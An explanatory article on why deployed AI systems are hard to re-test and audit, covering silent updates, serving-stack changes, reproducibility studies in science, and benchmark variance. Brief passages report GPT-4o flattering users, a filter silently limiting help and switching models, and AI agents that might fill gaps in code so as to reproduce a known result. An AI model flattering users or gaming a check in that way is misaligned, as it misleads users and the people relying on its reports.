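# Reproducibility and independent auditability of deployed AI systems

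## What it means to re-run a deployed AI system

An AI test is reproducible to the degree that someone other than the original tester can run it again and get a comparable result. An AI system is independently auditable to the degree that people outside the company that operates it can test it and tell which system they tested. Both are harder to achieve with chatbots and other AI services that run on the company's own machines, because the company can change the service between the first test and the second without changing its name.

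### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a comma. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. In the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, the software picks at random from the more likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, it keeps just enough of these tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, which excludes most nonsense.

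Two settings govern the draw. One is the temperature, $T$. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Three candidates with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$ have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top candidate. The other setting is the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed gives the same series of draws. Some providers also return a token's log probability (logprob), the logarithm of $p_i$, so a tester can see how close the runner-up's probability was to the top candidate's.

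A tester who sets the temperature to 0 and fixes the seed removes the deliberate randomness, though some accidental variation remains. These settings are not enough to guarantee that the same test can be run next month. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish such controls, which reduce variation while one version of a model is in place, from a true replay, which also requires that version to stay in place.

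### The layers around the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a text into probabilities. Users of a deployed system reach the weights only through the serving stack, which is everything else in the service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a public model name as a route to a service that the provider assembles for each request. Any layer of that service can change while the others stay the same.

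- Weights: in April 2025 OpenAI put a newly trained version of its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT under the old name. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began to withdraw it within days and conceded, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.
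- System prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text): on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its programming tool Claude Code that capped most final answers at 100 words. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, the tests before launch had shown no harm. A broader set then turned up a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out after four days.
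- Safety filters (classifiers that screen requests): Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that limited the model's help on frontier AI development and did not notify the user. Fortune (2026) traced the backlash to one paragraph in a 319-page safety document. Within days Anthropic changed course, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces: flagged requests would now go, visibly, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
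- Retrieval (search results, files and stored memories that the system reads before it answers): an answer that rests on a web search can change because the web did. It can even come from a different model, since Fable 5's filters also check retrieved material, and Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block.
- Routing (which servers handle a request): in August 2025 a fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine rebalancing of traffic then pushed the share to 16% in the worst hour.
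- Settings: on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before it answers, from high to medium. It went back on 7 April after complaints.
- Software and hardware: Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip. In late August 2025 new code for picking tokens exposed a compiler fault on one of them, Google's TPUs, and the likeliest token sometimes vanished from consideration.

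A serving change is a change to the serving stack that leaves the weights the same. A model replacement occurs when a different model answers under the same name, or a successor takes over from a retired model. Either is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and date. The GPT-4o update is a silent update. The cut in reasoning effort is harder to classify because Anthropic explained it in a notice inside the product.

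Test results also depend on how the tester accesses the system. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, the programming interface through which outside software calls a model, so an auditor working through the API would have missed them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Fable 5's place, and Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log entry. Through the API, the same prompts got a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback. Two careful teams using different access routes could therefore have published different but accurate scores for "Claude Fable 5" in the same week.

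### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Repeating a test means running it again with the same team and set-up. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement, where it also implies a short interval between runs, according to *Artifact Review and Badging* from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Reproducing a result means a different team obtains it again using the original code, data and model. Replicating a result means reaching the same conclusion with newly built materials or a new sample.

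Suppose a team measures how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, using a set of prompts and a test harness (the code that sends prompts to a model, collects the answers and scores them). A second team is trying to reproduce the result if it reuses the same prompts and harness, and to replicate it if it writes its own.

Older documents may swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed many disciplines and found that some treat the words as synonyms and others give them opposite meanings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for recomputing a result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for new studies with their own data. ACM used the opposite definitions when it introduced badges in 2016 for papers whose results others had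 confirmed, then swapped them in 2020 on the advice of a US standards organisation (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A paper with a "Results Replicated" badge from before 15 May 2020 has therefore passed the check that ACM now calls "Results Reproduced". ACM left those papers unchanged. Its archived page of old definitions is now inconsistent, with old labels attached to new explanations in one list and the old usage intact further down.

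Under either vocabulary, reproduction presumes that the second team has access to what the first team used. ACM describes it as obtaining the result with the author's own artifacts, such as software, scripts and data. With a chatbot, the second team can copy every prompt and every line of the harness and still not know whether it has the original model.

### Three standards of sameness

Whoever compares two runs also has to decide how alike they must be.

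The strictest standard is identical output. The National Academies expect "near bitwise agreement" in many cases when one team reproduces another's computation. For a language model, this would mean asking for a summary of a contract twice at temperature 0 and getting exactly the same 200 words both times. Matches across many long answers are good evidence that the same computation ran again. A mismatch is much less informative, because a single different token early in an answer changes the text the model works from and can therefore change everything that follows.

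A looser standard requires only the same distribution of outputs. Suppose a model refuses a borderline medical question in 300 of 1,000 tries. Even if nothing changes, one try today and one tomorrow will differ in whether the model refuses 42% of the time. But if another 1,000 tries bring 310 refusals, the two sets are consistent with each other. Testers can use this standard to check whether two systems behave alike on the prompts in question. To claim that they do, a tester needs an equivalence test, which can support the claim that two results differ by less than a stated margin. Failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. Small samples can also easily miss rare faults. If the routing fault of August 2025 had struck requests independently at its initial rate of 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of seeing none affected.

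The loosest standard requires only that a re-run support the same conclusion. ACM's badge rules have only ever required agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with no difference large enough to change a paper's main claims. Under the rule of thumb on the secartifacts site for the 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, a result within 5% of the reported value counts as reproduced, and reviewers should consider qualitative agreement where that target is out of reach. Suppose a paper reports that model A refuses 62% of harmful requests and model B 41%, and a re-run finds 58% and 40%. A's figure is off by more than 5% of its reported value, but the conclusion holds because A still refuses far more often than B.

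This last standard tests whether a finding holds, but it is nearly useless for showing that the model is the same. If a provider replaced model A with a successor that also refuses more than B, the replication would succeed even though the model had changed.

### Who re-runs a test, and why

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes its definition of an audit from a recent book on the subject: a systematic evaluation of an AI system against claims, expectations or standards. A company's own staff can carry out an audit, though Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". Outside auditors, who do not answer to the company, include regulators such as the European Union's AI Office, specialist bodies that evaluate models before and after release, academics, journalists, and customers who want to know what they are building on. They need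 at least black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and observe outputs.

Audits give courts, regulators and the public findings to act on, but they do not enforce anything themselves. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to contest an audit when it cannot fault the audit's quality. A large part of the case for making audits repeatable is that a test is harder to dismiss when a third party can run it again.

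Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish three occasions for a re-run. Often the aim is to check a published claim, such as that a model resists a certain method of bypassing its safeguards. If the model is known not to have changed, a failed check means either that the claim was wrong or that the second team measured differently. With a hosted system, the provider may also have changed something in between, and the re-run alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the other two.

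An auditor may also want to know whether an old audit still holds. This question is most pressing for audits done before release, because the auditor tests a preliminary version and the public may get a different one. It also arises when something goes wrong with a released system. After reports in late December 2025 that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States intervened. Ristea and Mavroudis found that it was still unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed as the fix.

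The remaining reason to re-run a system is to check whether two hosts serve the same model. Cloud companies resell access to other firms' models, and the resold version can differ. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. They also found that Together AI and Groq both hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together AI disclosed that it ran the model at reduced numerical precision, a common way to save memory, but Groq did not state its precision.

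When a re-run is meant to check a published claim, reaching the same conclusion is usually enough. The other two reasons for re-running a system call for at least the same distribution of outputs, because they concern the system and not just a finding about it. An exception is a regulator who only needs a refusal rate to stay above some floor. That regulator can test the rate again without establishing whether the system is the same, but will learn nothing about behaviour the test does not cover.

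### Who controls change

How hard it is to re-run a deployed AI system depends mostly on who can alter it. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware can download its weights and run it. An auditor can keep the weights file and confirm years later that it is unchanged by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. The auditor also chooses the system prompt, settings and software, so nothing changes without the auditor's knowledge, although old code may stop working on new machines.

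A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and outsiders reach it only through an interface the provider controls. The provider can change any of the layers described above and decides when to withdraw the model. Different hosts can withdraw the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Many providers offer snapshots, which are named versions they promise to keep fixed, and aliases, which are general names they can point to newer versions over time. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A test report that identifies the model only as "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of them.

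Naming a snapshot identifies the version more precisely, but an outsider still has to trust the provider that what runs under that name hasn't changed. An attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware that identifies the software and model that ran, would give the outsider evidence to check, but only if the provider agrees to set one up.

When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the host controls the serving stack, as with any other hosted model. However, an auditor can download the same weights, run them under known conditions, and compare the host's outputs with those of a reference copy that the host cannot alter.

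## Why computational science results could not be re-run, and what helped

Computational scientists were asking for copies of research that they could run themselves long before audits of chatbots began. In the early 1990s, some noticed that they often could not re-run their own published work, let alone a colleague's.

### The demand for the whole environment

Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, made images of the earth's interior from seismic data. His group put a button in figure captions that rebuilt the figure from its data, parameters and programs, and shipped text, data and software together on a CD-ROM (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992, *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*). To check a document, someone deleted every figure marked reproducible, searched for any that survived, ran the build command, and looked at whether the figures came back. Claerbout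 and Karrenbach wrote that checking no longer needed an expert, since "a clerk can do it". Somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations in one progress report were reproducible.

In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) turned Claerbout's practice into a general demand that anyone who publishes a computed figure also publish the complete software environment that generates it. Their slogan was that a published article is "merely advertising of the scholarship". They illustrated the need with embarrassing stories, mostly their own. After one 18-hour day, they had a few hundred printed sheets and no sure way to tell which figures matched the settings in the paper. In another story, an author left the parameters out of a paper because nobody could remember which ones had produced the nice picture.

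Claerbout held that the method took little effort beyond filing one's work systematically, but they thought this grossly understated the work and discipline involved. Later evidence mostly supports them.

### How often re-runs failed

In February 2011, the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply data and code on request. *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (Stodden, Seiler and Ma, 2018) tested that rule on a random sample of 204 papers. As Zimmer recounts in *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*, 24 papers already came with their data and code. A student emailed requests for the other 180 and received material for 65. The team thus had material for 44% of the sample, and it reproduced the findings of 26%. Much of the code would not run without further information or specialist knowledge.

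Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, tested only whether they could get the code and build it into a working program. They started from 601 papers in ACM conferences and journals, then dropped those that needed unusual hardware or did not rely on code. For the rest, they searched the web for the code and emailed the authors. One assistant had 30 minutes to build each system, and if that failed, another had as long as needed. The team obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the remaining papers. More time raised the share to 48.3%, and including papers whose authors believed the code would build with reasonable effort raised it to 54.0%. The team did not check whether the programs reproduced the published results.

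Some of the reported failures were mistakes. Volunteers re-checked an earlier release of this study. Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* lists 34 systems that built even though the study had marked them as not building, and two confirmed failures. The volunteers chose what to re-check, so this is not an error rate for the whole study. Still, a failed re-run can reflect the checker's skill or patience as much as the original work. The volunteers could find these mistakes only because Collberg's group had published its data.

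Later studies automated the re-runs. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran 9,078 files written in the statistical language R, from 2,109 packages of data and code in Harvard's Dataverse archive. They ran each file in a clean environment under three versions of R, with a limit of one hour per file. Of the files that gave a clear outcome, 74% stopped with an error. A script that fixed common faults, such as references to folders on the author's own computer, cut the failure rate to 56% according to the paper's summary, or 60% according to its main table. These failure rates exclude the files that ran out of time, which were about half the total.

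In the largest of these studies, *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) collected the Jupyter notebooks behind 3,467 papers and ran them automatically. These notebooks store code, explanations and saved output together, so a checker can compare new output with old.

| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Found in code repositories linked to the papers | 27,271 |
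| Written in the language Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the software they need in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could still be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran to the end without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the saved ones | 879 |

Only 3% of the notebooks made it to the last row. This figure is not comparable with the 26% for *Science*, because an automatic pipeline stops at errors that a person might fix in a minute. Of the notebooks that ran to the end, 73% matched, so most of those that dropped out did so before there was any result to compare. The pattern was the same in ecology. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* (2024) reports that 28% of papers shared enough material to attempt a re-run, and the code ran for 27% of those, or 7% of all papers.

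### Four causes

The most common obstacle is that authors withhold code or data, or have lost them. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and could not get it from the authors in 76% of cases. The excuses Collberg and Proebsting collected are mostly mundane: the only student who understood the system had left, three disks had crashed at once, a company owned the code, or helping outsiders had taken more time than the group's own research. Jennifer Seiler, of the *Science* study, told Zimmer that the motive is more often shame about messy code than anything sinister.

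Undeclared dependencies were the next problem. A dependency is other software that the code uses, and the average R file in the Dataverse study had 4.3 dependencies. Almost no authors had recorded which versions they used. Trisovic and colleagues found just two packages that used renv, the standard R tool for recording versions.

Code can stop working even when its dependencies are listed. By default, R installs the newest version of a library, which may no longer work with code written for an older one. A third of the notebooks that listed their dependencies failed because some of those dependencies would no longer install. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault told Zimmer about an analysis of brain images that was practically impossible to run a few months after publication, mainly because Python packages had changed.

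Undocumented manual steps are the hardest to repair, since they may exist only in someone's memory. They include choosing a parameter by eye, cleaning a dataset by hand, or running scripts in an order that nobody wrote down. Results from Miske and colleagues give a sense of how much these steps matter. Their analysts reproduced 88% of papers at least approximately (within 15% of the reported effects) when they had the authors' data and code, 73% when they had only the data, and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

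Machine learning results can also fail to reproduce for reasons specific to the field, such as test data leaking into the training data or scores depending on the random seed.

### What the remedies achieved

Sharing rules have the best evidence behind them. They require authors to hand over data, code or both as a condition of publication, while they still have them. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018) reports that the share of articles in the journal *Cognition* stating that their data were available rose from 25% before a mandatory policy to 78% after it. The share with data that someone else could use rose from about 6% to 49%. Yet when the investigators tried to reproduce 35 of the articles with usable data, they fully succeeded with only 11 without the authors' help and another 11 with it.

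Rules seem to do more when someone checks compliance. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) covers 384 papers from the three leading political science journals. The share that reproduced in full rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted a common transparency policy to 79.8% after. The paper credits the combination of compulsory archiving and verification by the journal. Habits and software also changed over those years, so the policy may not explain the whole rise. Miske and colleagues found a similar gap between journals. Authors' data were available for 16% of papers in journals without such a rule and for 66% to 100% in journals with one. They treat the link between rules and successful reproduction as only suggestive. Most of the rules are in economics and political science, which may also differ from other fields in other ways.

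Code-sharing rules also need to ensure that the code stays available. *Science* tightened its policy in 2017 and now requires authors to deposit code in a permanent public archive. Such archives usually assign a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to one fixed deposit even if the author changes jobs or loses a disk. This prevents lost files and doubt about which version produced the result, but it doesn't make the code run. Most of the files in the Dataverse study failed even though every package had a DOI.

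Version pinning is meant to counter software decay. The author saves a list of the exact version of every library, and the checker's computer installs those versions instead of the newest ones. Too few authors in these samples did this for anyone to compare their success rate with everyone else's, so the case for pinning rests mostly on how failures happen. In the Dataverse results, R 3.2, released in 2015, did best on packages from 2016 and 2017, whose authors had probably used it. This hints that matching versions helps, but the overall link between a package's age and the best R version was not significant. Pinning fails once the old versions disappear from the servers that distribute them.

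Containers avoid that problem by shipping the software itself. A container is a file that bundles code with its libraries and most of the surrounding system, so that it runs the same way on different computers. In *MHub.ai*, Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) packaged 30 published AI models for medical imaging in containers, including the model weights. Each model comes with sample scans and reference outputs, and a test program compares the container's output with the reference. This is close to Claerbout's delete-and-rebuild check, and it catches a broken installation immediately. However, *MHub.ai* is a demonstration and reports no measured rise in how often outsiders succeed. Containers also need to be built before the software versions are forgotten. Trisovic and colleagues ran all their R files inside containers, but they built these years after the original work and could not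 recover versions that nobody had recorded. Collberg and Proebsting raised other concerns about virtual machines, a heavier form of the same idea. The software that opens them may disappear, old systems inside them lack security fixes, and they distort measurements of speed.

Even with a container, the program inside may not come from the published source code, whether by accident or because someone tampered with it. Reproducible builds make this possible to check. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a program that is identical bit for bit. Two parties can then build the program separately and compare the results. Debian and NixOS, two versions of the Linux operating system, have invested heavily in reproducible builds, largely to guard against compromised build servers. A match ties the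 program to its source, but it doesn't show that the program is correct or that the author used it for the paper. The method also works poorly for AI models. Hatta points out that someone who has all the published code and data for a model may still not get identical weights, since these also depend on the hardware and on how the training run was scheduled.

An accepted paper earns an artifact badge if its authors submit their software and data and reviewers succeed in running them. A badge for reproduced results is therefore direct evidence of at least one successful re-run. The main weakness is low participation. At PLDI, a conference on programming languages, 12 of 52 papers passed in 2014 and 27 of 58 in 2015. At SIGMOD, a database conference, *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) puts the share of authors who submitted at 25% to 30% over 15 years. Submission is voluntary,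 and the authors who submit are probably those most confident in their code, so these figures cannot show that badges made papers easier to re-run.

A badge also certifies only what was checked before it was awarded. The journal *Psychological Science* gave badges for open data. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2021) examined 25 articles with the badge and could reproduce only 9 without asking the authors. The main cause was unclear reporting of the analysis, and a badge for sharing data does not require clear reporting.

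### AI agents as checkers

*Assessing data availability and research reproducibility in hydrology and water resources* (2019) reports that reproducing a single hydrology paper typically took between 25 and 86 minutes. At that pace, the 384 political science papers would take one person 160 to 550 hours.

*Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted workflow, instead of a person, to fetch the materials, rebuild the software environment, run the code and compare the output with the published tables. It covered 3,382 statistical models and fully reproduced 237 (94.4%) of the 251 papers whose replication packages it could get. The papers came from top journals and many had already been verified, so the rate will be lower elsewhere. But the result suggests that many of the failures in earlier automatic studies could have been repaired if someone had had the time.

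Agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, have quickly become better at reproducing published results. *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) cites early, now outdated scores on PaperBench, OpenAI's test of replicating machine learning papers, where the best agent scored 21.0% and human experts scored 41.4%. Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the code and data of published social science studies, in a sealed environment without web search. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) study a harder task, in which the agent gets the data and the paper's description of the method and must write the analysis itself. Success at this task also shows that the paper describes its method well enough to follow.

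Agents can check studies cheaply, but their checks can be wrong. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) points out that many earlier tests of agents contain only studies that reproduce or replicate, so an agent that approved everything would get full marks. It therefore includes claims known to have failed.

Repairing code so that it runs again can also change the analysis. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) tests whether AI can fix missing packages, broken file paths, version conflicts and incomplete logic. Fixing packages and file paths usually leaves the analysis unchanged. Filling in missing logic requires guessing what the original researchers did, and an AI agent that knows the published result could choose guesses that reproduce it. Anyone who uses agents to check a result therefore needs a record of every change the agents made.

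With those precautions, cost is no longer a good reason to check only a sample. In mid-2025, 19.4% of the 62 journals that Miske and colleagues surveyed tested reproducibility before publication. Agents could make such tests routine, but only for papers with accessible replication packages. In the political science sample, 133 papers had no accessible package, compared with 14 that had one but fell short.

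### Holding a copy

These remedies all work only if the checker can get a copy of what is being tested. A DOI leads to files that anyone can download, a container includes the software, and a reproducible build starts from source code that the checker has. An AI agent that does the checking in a person's place needs the same materials.

Claerbout and Karrenbach tried remote execution in 1992. Readers in Colorado and Hawaii opened the group's documents over the network and pressed buttons to regenerate figures, while the software ran at Stanford. The researchers thought this had a great future, but readers had to trust Stanford that the program behind the button was still the one that had made the original figure. The researchers were stricter about their own papers, where they labelled any result that relied on proprietary software or unconventional hardware "nonreproducible".

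A test of a hosted model would get that label, because the auditor can put the whole test harness in a container but not the model.

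## Why machine-learning benchmark results could not be re-run, and what helped

Machine learning researchers usually had a copy of the model, or the code to train one, but many of their results still failed to hold up, often in ways that a container could not have prevented. Most of these results were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Sometimes the code ran but gave a different score, and sometimes it gave the published score but the researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

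### Random seeds and details of the code

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used the TRPO algorithm to teach a simulated robot to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a reader could have taken them for the results of two different algorithms. This shows that five runs can mislead, but one split on one task can't show how often they do. Some researchers at the time averaged fewer than five runs, and others published only their best few.

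Results also depended on which code was used. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings on the same task and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. Papers often left out the programming details behind such gaps.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) followed up with a statistical method for choosing the number of runs. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one arbitrary choice at a time on five tasks, training the model 200 times for each. The selection of training and test examples caused the most variance. The seed for the model's starting weights, which researchers most often varied, generally caused less than half as much. Tuning the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, added about as much variance as the starting weights. In total,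 the variation was about as large as the improvements that papers typically reported.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often researchers would pick the wrong winner. Comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Their preferred rule, which counts how often one method beats the other across many paired runs, cut these errors to about 5% and 30%.

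They also found that varying as many arbitrary choices as possible helps. If all the runs share a lucky choice, averaging more of them does not remove its effect. So while fixing the seed helps to reproduce a particular number, researchers should vary it to test whether the conclusion holds.

### Untuned baselines

A new method looks better if the older methods it is compared with, known as baselines, are poorly tuned. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 conference papers that used neural networks to recommend items to users. They could reproduce 7 with reasonable effort. They then added simple, older baselines and tried 35 settings for each. Six of the 7 neural methods often lost to these baselines. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

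One of the 7 papers did not explain how its authors had tuned the baselines. On one of its datasets, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for the neural method. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

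All of these methods had passed the reproduction test, so a re-run alone would have supported the original claims. The problem appeared only when someone compared them with better competitors. Similarly, an auditor who re-runs a company's comparison of its model with a rival's could reproduce the published numbers exactly and still miss that the rival's model ran with poor settings.

### Data leakage

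Data leakage occurs when a model's test score benefits from information that the model would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 reviews from 17 fields that had found such errors, in 329 papers altogether. They call this a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. They distinguish eight types:

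| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing a model on the data that trained it |
| Joint preparation of training and test data | Filling in missing values with estimates based on both sets |
| Choosing inputs with the test data | Keeping the variables that predict best on the test set |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
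| Leakage from the future | Training on events that happened after those in the test set |
| Related samples | Images of the same patient are in both sets |
| Biased test set | Leaving out borderline cases when testing a diagnosis of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-analysed research on predicting civil wars, where complex machine learning models seemed to far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers that had a separate test set and had shared all their code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models were better, and only those four had leakage. Three used data whose missing values had been filled in incorrectly, and the fourth used some inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome.

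With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers. Re-running the shared code would not have exposed the errors either, because they were in the code.

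### Checklists, code submission and info sheets

Conferences first tried to solve these problems by asking authors for more information. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) describes the measures at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's largest conferences. Authors filled in a checklist covering details such as the number of runs and how they had chosen hyperparameters. The conference also expected them to release code if their paper was accepted. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half the year before to about three quarters, though code sharing was already becoming more common.

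A checklist mostly catches omissions, which a careful reader could also notice. It is less useful against leakage, because authors who have contaminated their test data usually believe they have not. Peer reviewers with access to the code could find such errors, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that they often don't have time to look.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose model info sheets as a compromise. Authors must argue in writing that the training data never influenced the test data or vice versa, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the paper is about. A reviewer can then challenge a specific statement, such as "we filled in missing values after splitting the data". Kapoor and Narayanan judge that the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. But they judged this themselves, after finding the errors, so it is weak evidence of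 how well the sheets would work for other authors and reviewers. They also acknowledge that nobody can check a sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer could give reviewers false confidence.

NeurIPS 2019 also had a reproducibility challenge, in which volunteers, many of them students, chose accepted papers and tried to reproduce their results. Such a challenge can reveal missing details and code that gives different numbers from those published. It can't give a failure rate for the whole field, because the volunteers choose the papers. The recommender and civil-war studies suggest that volunteers will miss many of the most serious errors unless they add new baselines or inspect the data preparation.

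### One benchmark, three scores

Language models brought a new difficulty, because researchers could download the same model, ask it the same questions and still get different scores. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, than in Meta's paper.

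Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the test harness. It compared three harnesses whose prompts differed only slightly but whose methods of scoring the model's answer differed. The benchmark's original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. HELM, from Stanford University, scored what the model wrote. The harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, including their text.

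| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B scores well above Falcon-40B on MMLU under two of the three harnesses and below it under the third. If a paper reported only an "MMLU score", readers could not tell which harness had produced it.

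EleutherAI's community changed its harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running every model. A separate fault in how the harness handled spaces had lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models. After one user complained that the leaderboard listed a model at 59.2 instead of 66.1, Hugging Face staff confirmed the fault and re-ran the affected models.

A shared harness removes differences that readers cannot see in a paper, and one repair fixes everyone's future scores. But its faults also affect everyone who uses it, so two teams with the faulty version would have got the same wrong score. Users could trace these faults because the harness was public and the LLaMA paper reported another score they could compare with their own.

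### Prompt format

Even with the same harness, the layout of the prompt can change the score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". In an extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task varied by 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points.

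Format also changed which model won. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, the loser won by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. The significance test accounted for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for the choice of format.

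Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation to two scoring methods. One compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, and the other is strict text matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Sclar and colleagues had used both methods, so their largest gaps probably overstate how much the models' understanding changed. According to *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), using another language model to judge answers restores agreement between rankings.

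However, a judge also needs a prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used 12 differently worded judge prompts to score the same answers from six models for harmfulness. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their places, but those in between sometimes swapped. Newer models are also sensitive to changes in their own prompts. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. Small effects like this matter little when one model is far ahead but can decide a close ranking.

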